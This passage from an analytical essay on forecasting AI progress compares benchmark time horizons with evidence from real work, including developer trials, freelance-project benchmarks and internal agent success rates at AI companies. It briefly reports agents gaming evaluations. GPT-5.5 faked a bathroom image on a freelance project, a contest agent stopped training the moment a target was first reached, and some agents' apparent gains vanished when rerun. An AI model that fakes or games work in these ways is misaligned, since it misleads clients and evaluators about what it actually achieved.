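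A gap measured in percentage points can also widen while the share of passing solutions that maintainers accept stays the same. The number of solutions that passed the tests rose from 30 out of 95 for the oldest model to 63 out of 95 for the newest. If maintainers had always accepted about 57% of passing solutions, roughly the corrected average for the five models, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR observed. The data therefore give no reason to think that newer models' passing solutions are less acceptable than older models', and the number of useful solutions may have grown in proportion to the benchmark score.

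### The developer trial and its successor

METR's randomised trial measured how long experienced open-source developers took to finish tasks with and without AI. Between February and June 2025, the developers picked tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The result surprised METR because the leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified at the time. The maintainers' review makes it a little less surprising, because a developer has to read and repair a solution that works but isn't acceptable.

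METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither interval rules out no effect. The Indian Express reported a speed-up of about 20%, which is close to the estimate for the ten returning developers.

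The second trial missed many of the cases in which AI helps most. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

Leaving out a single task like that can hide most of the effect. For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, plus one task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 22, but if the developer leaves the long task out, the trial will measure no speed-up.

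Agents also made the time records unreliable. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If the agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, it's unclear whether the developer should record an hour or ten minutes. Randomly assigning the tasks doesn't solve this, and it doesn't correct for tasks that developers never submitted.

METR believes that its raw figures understate the benefit, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the acceleration from recent models as material. That reading of the direction is reasonable, but the change from 19% slower to 18% faster is not a usable growth rate because the pay, the participants and the choice of tasks changed along with the tools. METR's later pilot, which compared people using Claude Opus 4.6 with people using Claude Fable 5, avoids the recruitment problem because nobody has to work without AI.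 It measures the gain from one model to the next, which is needed to estimate a trend, but not the total benefit of using AI.

### The expenditure horizon

Time horizons don't account for the cost of the work. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on an optimisation problem. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the person achieves more on larger ones, because agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then find few others.

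METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 improvements. Two of the most active contestants told METR they spent about 140 hours on six records, which together made training 9.8% faster. METR combined this with a language model's estimates of the effort behind all the records to estimate that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

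METR then gave agents up to $10,000 each, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so their expenditure horizon is $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, human contestants would have achieved a speed-up of about 4% for $10,000.

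The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the speed-up from Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called most of the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". One trick the maintainer rejected was stopping training as soon as the model's score first reached the target.

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, as METR's own check makes clear:

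| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, which is in the same range as the time horizons of leading models in 2026. This match could easily be a coincidence, since the other two rows give 48 minutes and 96 hours for the same model, so it is only weak evidence that benchmark ability carried over fairly well to this contest. METR also warns that converting dollars to hours is awkward here because experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs.

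Other errors bias the result in both directions. Agents had already contributed to the record METR started from, which left fewer easy improvements to find. But the companies may have trained their models on the contest, which would make the agents look better than they would on a new problem.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and that the measure covers agents working alone, whereas researchers mostly use AI as a tool. METR (2026) has since included a limited-budget version of the contest as one of five tasks in its testing of Claude Opus 5.5. Repeating this task on each new model would produce a trend. The July results show that newer models do better, but a growth rate cannot be calculated from a baseline of zero.

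### Freelance projects and office work

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on work far outside software. Its 240 projects come from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Three reviewers compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

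When the benchmark came out, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That increase is too large to be chance. Taken at face value, the rate doubled about every three months.

Part of the rise came from better elicitation. The Center for AI Safety, which built the benchmark with Scale AI, raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50 for most new models and $150 for Claude Fable 5. It also gave agents stronger scaffolds and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved. Testing an old model under the new conditions would separate the effect of these changes from improvements in the models themselves, but nobody has published such a score.

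The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge to replace the human reviewers, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched theirs. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

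The AI judge's scores rose sixfold from the earlier models to Claude Opus 4.8, while the human scores rose two and a half times. This is the clearest case so far of automatic scoring exaggerating the rate of progress as well as the level. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could catch this only by opening the crude 3D model underneath. The AI judge did rank the models almost correctly. The evidence still comes from two models and one judge, and an AI judge may fail differently from a software test.

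Success on these projects doesn't fall as human working time rises. Agents finish some long design and coding jobs in minutes but can't transcribe a short piece of music, so a forecaster can't turn the 15.8% score into a time horizon. A high score wouldn't mean that agents could replace freelancers, either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the projects are well defined and self-contained, and the benchmark leaves out any work that involves talking to the client.

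Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which depends more on context. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, though two of those tested were at the top of its capability index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An agent can evidently meet most of the criteria and still produce work that the employer wouldn't accept.

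### Coding activity and finished software

More code doesn't necessarily lead to more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

Amdahl's law can account for a difference of this size. A rise of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and the rest takes as long as before, the whole release becomes

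1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3 times as fast

If coding is 36% of the work, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.56 times as fast. As long as the other work stays slow, the gap between coding activity and output will widen as coding agents improve. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, though, and other explanations are possible, such as longer code for the same function or projects that are never released. Epoch AI finds in its polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, which is consistent with the remaining parts limiting overall speed.

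Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. His argument assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. If agents write longer code than people do, the true gain is smaller. Kwa says some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

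### Telling a delay from a slower trend

Forecasters can tell a constant gap from a growing one when the same measure covers two kinds of work for several years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found a constant gap for computer use, where time horizons lag by about two years but double at a similar rate. But horizons on practice problems for a US mathematics competition doubled about every three months, while those for Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double. Applying the mathematics trend to driving would make a forecast less accurate every year.

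None of the studies of useful work has such a long series. The maintainers' review has the best data, with five models graded in the same way, but its standard error is too large to distinguish a difference of less than about 11 points a year from chance. METR's August 2025 comparison tested only one model, so it can measure the size of the gap but not whether the gap is changing. The two developer trials and the expenditure horizon show improvement but don't give a reliable rate. The Remote Labor Index can detect a growing gap between its human and automated graders, but that doesn't show that the gap between real work and METR's time horizons is growing.

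The difference matters a great deal for dates. Suppose benchmark horizons double every 131 days and a milestone is five doublings away. Suppose also that the horizon for useful work is now eight times shorter, which is three more doublings:

| Gap between the benchmark and useful work | Doubling time for useful work | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| Eightfold and constant | 131 days | 2.9 years |
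| Eightfold and doubling every year | 204 days | 4.5 years |

The constant gap adds 13 months to the forecast for every milestone, while the growing gap adds more for more distant milestones. The existing studies are too small and too short to rule out a growing gap.

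## Company records of agents' success on their own research work

AI companies can observe agents doing useful work on a scale that outside evaluators can't match, because their own researchers give agents tasks all day. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published success rates for such tasks, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. OpenAI's records are the most detailed and cover enough months to test whether the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on real work is growing.

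### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI takes its tasks from sessions in which its research staff use coding agents. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI describes an "agentic classifier", an AI system that judges whether the agent succeeded at the task the researcher gave it. A task's length is an estimate of how long a person would have needed to do it.

The company counts only tasks whose outcome it can determine, and its chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The records cover most but not all of the agents' use. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

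OpenAI's researchers choose the tasks themselves, so the records reflect real demand. But the tasks change from month to month, unlike those in METR's suite.

OpenAI's September report covers January to July. Success rates rose at several task lengths, but in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once. The November report covers March to October, and OpenAI describes its rates as the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the company had also updated its method, so joining the two reports into one series would be a mistake.

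### Results from March to October 2026

The estimated success rate for tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Measured by the odds of success (successes divided by failures), the agents improved more on the longer tasks, by a factor of 3.6 compared with 2.9 on the shorter ones.

Rates also varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

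| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader task categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

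In October, doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by 11 points, while switching from monitoring runs to writing inference code lowered it by 54. A forecaster therefore learns more from the kind of work a task involves than from whether it takes three hours or six. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over work that agents already do well and work at which they mostly fail.

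### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark charts badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents at about 16 minutes. This is higher than OpenAI's raw data would give, because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model. Naam reads an 80% horizon of about nine minutes from it. The chart covers only one period, so it provides some evidence about the level of ability but none about the rate of improvement.

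Naam then compares both figures with horizons inferred from Epoch AI's capability index. Among the models METR has tested, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. This rule gives horizons of roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, 41 times Google's. Both are longer than the four hours he reads from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview, so the comparison depends on the rule still holding for newer models.

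Part of the gap probably comes from whose time each side counts. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a researcher who knows the code would take, each of its hours represents much more work than one of METR's. Naam acknowledges that this difference could be as large as tenfold. A tenfold difference would reduce his gap from a factor of 33 to about three.

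However, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A difference in whose time is counted can't explain a growing gap.

### A worked example with OpenAI's four figures

The claim can be tried out on OpenAI's published rates for March and October, using METR's logistic formula for success against task length. Taking logarithms of the odds turns that formula into

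ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

where *P* is the success rate, *t* the task length, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* the slope. On a logarithmic scale the midpoints of the two ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart before rounding.

In March, the left side is ln(0.23/0.77) = −1.21 for the shorter tasks and ln(0.13/0.87) = −1.90 for the longer ones. The difference gives a slope of 0.69 per doubling. The 50% horizon is 1.21/0.69 = 1.74 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 51 minutes. The 80% horizon is another ln 4/0.69 = 2 doublings shorter, or about 13 minutes.

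The October figures are −0.16 and −0.62, so the slope is 0.46. The 50% horizon is 133 minutes. Because the slope is flatter, the 80% horizon is now three doublings below that instead of two, at about 16 minutes. Over seven months, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third, and at that rate it would take about 19 months to double.

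Both sides can find support in the same four numbers. METR's November update implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon would have grown by a factor of 3.8 between March and October, and the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's work would have widened by about 45% at the 50% level and almost tripled at the 80% level.

The 80% result is very fragile, though. Each month has only two task-length ranges, the minimum needed to draw a curve, which leaves no data to check the curve's shape. Both 80% horizons are also far below two hours, the length of the shortest task in either range. If the October success rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and at 38% it would be under 7 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 121 and 141 minutes.

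Another problem is that impossible requests lower the measured success rate. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach a measured rate of 80%, and if one in five is impossible, it must complete all of the others. The table shows how much the results change when the fit allows for impossible requests, or when it assumes the same slope for March and October, as in the versions of METR's analysis that predicted new tasks best.

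| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates, separate slopes | 51 to 133 minutes | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% of requests impossible | 60 to 181 minutes | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% of requests impossible | 72 to 248 minutes | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |
| One slope for both months | 37 to 150 minutes | 7 to 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

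The shared slope reproduces all four of OpenAI's published rates to within 1.5 percentage points. Two ranges are therefore not enough to tell whether the 80% horizon barely moved or quadrupled. The doubling time of the 50% horizon is much more stable, at between 3.5 and 5 months in every row.

The slopes are plausible. METR considers human time too weak a guide to difficulty when most models on a benchmark have slopes below 0.25. OpenAI's slopes for both months are well above that and close to those in METR's own data.

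OpenAI's success rates for shorter tasks would help show whether separate slopes or a shared slope fits better. Success on 15-minute tasks should have risen from 77% in March to 81% in October with separate slopes, and from 68% to 87% with a shared slope. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for October favours the separate slopes for that month, especially since he had already adjusted it upward. But his argument about growth depends on the same adjustment applying in every month, and the table shows that a modest share of impossible requests can halve the doubling time.

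### Changing tasks and AI graders

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). Such changes could raise or lower the success rate.

People tend to give agents harder work as they learn to trust them. A three-hour task in October may therefore be harder than a three-hour task in March, in which case the success rate would understate the agents' improvement. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work.

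The same report also contains evidence for the opposite conclusion. Agent use grew in every category between January and August, but especially in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. If a fifth of the tasks in one range were monitoring and the rest were inference code, agents would succeed at 36% of them overall, at the rates in the table. If monitoring rose to half of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

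That is a large effect compared with the actual rise of 23 points, but a different mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The March rate of 23% is lower than October's rate for inference code, the weakest kind of work in the table. For the mix to explain everything, researchers would have had to delegate almost nothing but the hardest work in March. This is only suggestive, because the breakdown by kind of work isn't limited to tasks of two to four hours. A much better test, which OpenAI could do, would be to run October's agents on a sample of March's tasks.

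AI grading adds another source of error. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index matched human grading of older models but was too lenient with newer ones. Grading is easier for OpenAI's classifier when it can check something like whether a training run started. But TechRadar reports that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If newer agents make mistakes that are harder to notice, an AI grader will overstate their improvement.

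Dropping the uncertain cases can matter just as much. Suppose the classifier leaves 30 of 100 tasks undecided and labels 46% of the others successful. The true success rate could be from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of those 30 succeeded. The measured growth rate is still reliable only if the share of undecided cases and their true success rate stay about the same over time.

More spending may also have raised the success rate. At list prices, the median researcher used over $600 worth of agent work a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. In October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. Much of that increase must come from people running more agents at once, but some may come from longer attempts at each task. The records don't separate the effects of models, budgets and working habits, so a higher success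 rate doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

### Unreliable agents can still be valuable

OpenAI's staff seem to find agents useful in research even though the agents' 80% horizon is short. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. In another survey, of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. These answers are hypothetical and come from people who like the tools, so they are weak evidence of how much agents speed up research.

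People might value an agent even if it fails more than half the time. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour giving it a 2.8-hour task and checking the result. With a 46% success rate, that half hour saves 1.3 hours of work on average, provided that checking reliably finds the failures. The speed-up from using agents can therefore be large even while their success rate without help is modest.

People still supply most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with important insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main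 ideas for both models. These accounts are recollections about a few ideas, but they fit the shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering but failed at deciding what to do with the results.

### Anthropic's measures of automation

Anthropic has published less detail about success on individual tasks. Its headline measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which it says rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The measure is closer to a division of labour than to a success rate, because it doesn't show how often Claude's work was good enough to use.

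The eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge is also hard to interpret. If research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding once took half the time, then faster coding can at most double the amount of useful code. So either extra code can partly replace other work, or much of the code adds little.

One reader commenting on Kwa's note about these figures reports that their team tests more product ideas in code than before but finds good ones about as often. The amount of code alone doesn't show how much faster research has become.

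Staff surveys are inconclusive too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier studies had shown that people judge their own speed-up badly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that by October, staff in informal Slack polls rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considered these answers very weak evidence too, because staff gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

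### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR therefore looked for evidence of faster progress in the models themselves. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their conclusions on 5 November. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and data on spending and code, and they held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to Zvi, who quotes the report at length.

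METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and model credits, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's own benchmark index, which showed a 1.9-fold speed-up. Three unreleased models that finished training between July and October strengthen the evidence for a speed-up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7 times, which did not include the newest of these models.

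METR also attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. If "twice as fast" is right and the share applies to the extra speed, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before. Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people rather than working independently. That is compatible with OpenAI's modest success rates, since agents can save researchers time without finishing long tasks unaided.

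The case for crediting AI with the speedup rests partly on timing. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, notes that progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role at first, with AI's contribution growing later. The timing alone can't separate AI's contribution from those other causes, especially since Anthropic was changing many other things at the same time.

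Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. Infobae reports that even those who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and says of AI's effect on research that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

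His reason for secrecy is serious, but it leaves the most important number in the study, METR's estimate of AI's share, as an expert judgement. Outsiders can't test that estimate the way they can test OpenAI's result, which turns out to be fragile when they refit its four published rates.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the public evidence differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. According to Rodriguez, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before after allowing for this jump. That is still within METR's range. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the index scores are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted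 evidence made it take the result more seriously.

Catching up with competitors could also make one company's progress look faster. Anthropic's acceleration is smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been behind its competitors, or that its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced that it was right.

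OpenAI's index gives some support to the catch-up explanation. TechRadar reports that the company's models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, and the two indexes use different sets of benchmarks. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, so a general doubling from AI assistance should eventually appear there. The doubling may not be visible yet, because even in May 2026 agents ran for only about half a workday per researcher per day.

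Increased spending is another possible cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but spending also pays for staff, data, experiments and the agents themselves. The explanations based on spending and on AI use may therefore overlap, because an economist would count money spent running Claude as a research assistant as an input, while METR would count it as a use of AI. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

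The exact factor matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at at least 1.5. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data, which is consistent with Anthropic's wording but hardly distinguishable from two, given METR's wide interval. KSL reports that METR still judged that the public August report understated the acceleration.

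According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. That is now the company's official position, but the evidence still concerns tasks with clear answers. Monthly success rates like OpenAI's, from Anthropic's own researchers, would help show whether its work without clear answers has also sped up.

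## How forecasters combine the evidence and how their forecasts have fared

Forecasters need both benchmark trends and workplace evidence to predict when AI will be able to do a real job. Benchmark trends measure how fast AI is improving, but only on well-defined tasks, while company records and case studies show how well it does real work but don't give a reliable rate of improvement. Some forecasters add a delay to the benchmark trend, and some use individual cases to correct it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, feeds several kinds of data into one model.

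### Delaying the benchmark trend

Suppose that time horizons on benchmarks are *g* times as long as on real work. Agents can then do real work of a given length once the benchmark horizon has grown by another factor of *g*. If horizons double every *d* months, this takes

delay = *d* × log₂(*g*)

Naam puts the gap between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's own research tasks at 33-fold. Closing it would take five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. He points out that under exponential growth even a 100-fold gap would take only seven doublings, or about two years, to close. Errors in the estimated gap therefore have little effect on the forecast, and a forecaster who puts the gap at half its true size is off by only 3.6 months.

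The result still depends on which gap goes into the formula. Naam's figure is for 80% reliability. At 50%, METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, while OpenAI's published success rates for October imply about 2 hours 13 minutes, so the gap is 18-fold and the delay is 15 months. The unit of time matters more, because insiders may need as little as a tenth of the hours that METR counts. The full 18-month delay applies if the milestone is measured in an insider's hours, but if it is measured in METR's hours, the gap could be as small as 3.3-fold and the delay six months.

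Naam himself rejects a fixed delay, because he thinks the gap is growing. OpenAI's published rates imply a 50% horizon that doubled about every five months between March and October. Benchmark horizons would double 3.3 times a year and real-work horizons 2.4 times, so the gap would grow by nearly one doubling a year, from 33-fold to 63-fold after twelve months. With different doubling times for benchmarks (*d*) and real work (*w*), and a milestone that the benchmark horizon reaches after *T* months, the formula becomes

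delay = *w* × log₂(*g*) + (*w*/*d* − 1) × *T*

| When the benchmark horizon reaches the milestone | Delay with a constant 33-fold gap | Delay if real-work horizons double every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 18 months | 25 months |
| In one year | 18 months | 30 months |
| In two years | 18 months | 35 months |

The delay in the last column gets longer for more distant milestones, so a forecaster can't measure the gap once and add the same delay to every date. But the choice between the two columns rests on very little data, because the five-month figure comes from only four success rates. Another reasonable fit to the same rates gives 3.5 months, and with that figure the gap would hardly change.

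### Using cases to check the trend

A single case can't show how often models succeed, but it can show that the trend is misleading about a particular kind of work. A success is stronger evidence than a failure because it shows that a model can do the task, whereas a model that failed might have succeeded with a different scaffold, budget or set of instructions.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that a model has an ability and a 50% chance that the test set-up is suitable. A capable model succeeds in 60% of runs in a suitable set-up and never in an unsuitable one, so it fails 70% of the time overall. One failure then lowers the probability that the model is capable only from 50% to 41%, while one success raises it from 50% to 97%, even if graders wrongly pass 1% of attempts by incapable models. After a first failure, a second in the same set-up lowers the probability to 37%, and a second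 in an unrelated set-up lowers it to 33%. Repeating the shadow evaluation in Codex after the failures in OpenClaw was therefore more informative than another run in OpenClaw would have been. These figures hold only if every attempt is reported, and unreported failures make a published success much weaker evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, used successful cases to adjust the trend upwards. In February 2026, she noted in Planned Obsolescence that METR had just measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but that agents had already written a browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. She concluded that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. Results on METR's own tasks also supported a longer horizon. Of the 19 software tasks longer than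 eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

In METR's update of November 2026, the rising time horizons on their own suggest that agents will soon do most AI research work, but the results on judgement tasks count against that. Faisal reports that no model met the standard on judgement-heavy work, so the "borderline" grade that recent models received for designing evaluations may not apply to the other judgement tasks.

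Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. There is good evidence for this claim, which is narrower than the claim that AI research is close to full automation. The horizons are evidence of growth in the part of research that a program can check. The judgement tasks show that the models of late 2026, at least as METR ran them, lack something that full automation would need. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed the new tasks but said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

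The failed judgement tasks are good evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers, but they do little to show that it isn't speeding up their work. In its report on Anthropic two weeks earlier, METR had estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, while people still directed the work. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about such obstacles several times.

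This method's weakness is that it has no rule for how much a case counts, so each forecaster decides. The same November results could move one forecaster's date for automated research by a year and leave another's unchanged.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project states its assumptions explicitly in a model. For most of 2026 its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) a company needs to build one, and when a company will have that much. Nobody can observe the compute requirement, so the modellers infer it from an observable trend.

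At first they used only METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, had moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

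The new doubling time probably mattered more than the lower requirement. Naam reads an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's chart, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take nine more doublings. Shortening each doubling by 1.5 months brings the date forward by about 13 months. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, but this change is harder to defend because no measurement supports it.

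Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about how much the trend will steepen, and different assumptions about this give very different dates.

Cotra's essay helps explain why the required horizon is so uncertain. A one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project can be divided fairly well, and people always break up projects that take years. If a long software project is really a set of shorter tasks, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough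 might take two months. A colleague of hers proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task would take a large team rather than one person. By that measure, a one-year solo project might count as a few weeks, and the required horizon would be much shorter.

### Forecasting from coding uplift

In August, Lifland and colleagues added revenue and coding uplift to the model as alternatives to time horizons. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and the group prefers it because an Automated Coder's uplift is easier to guess than its horizon. In a simplified version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

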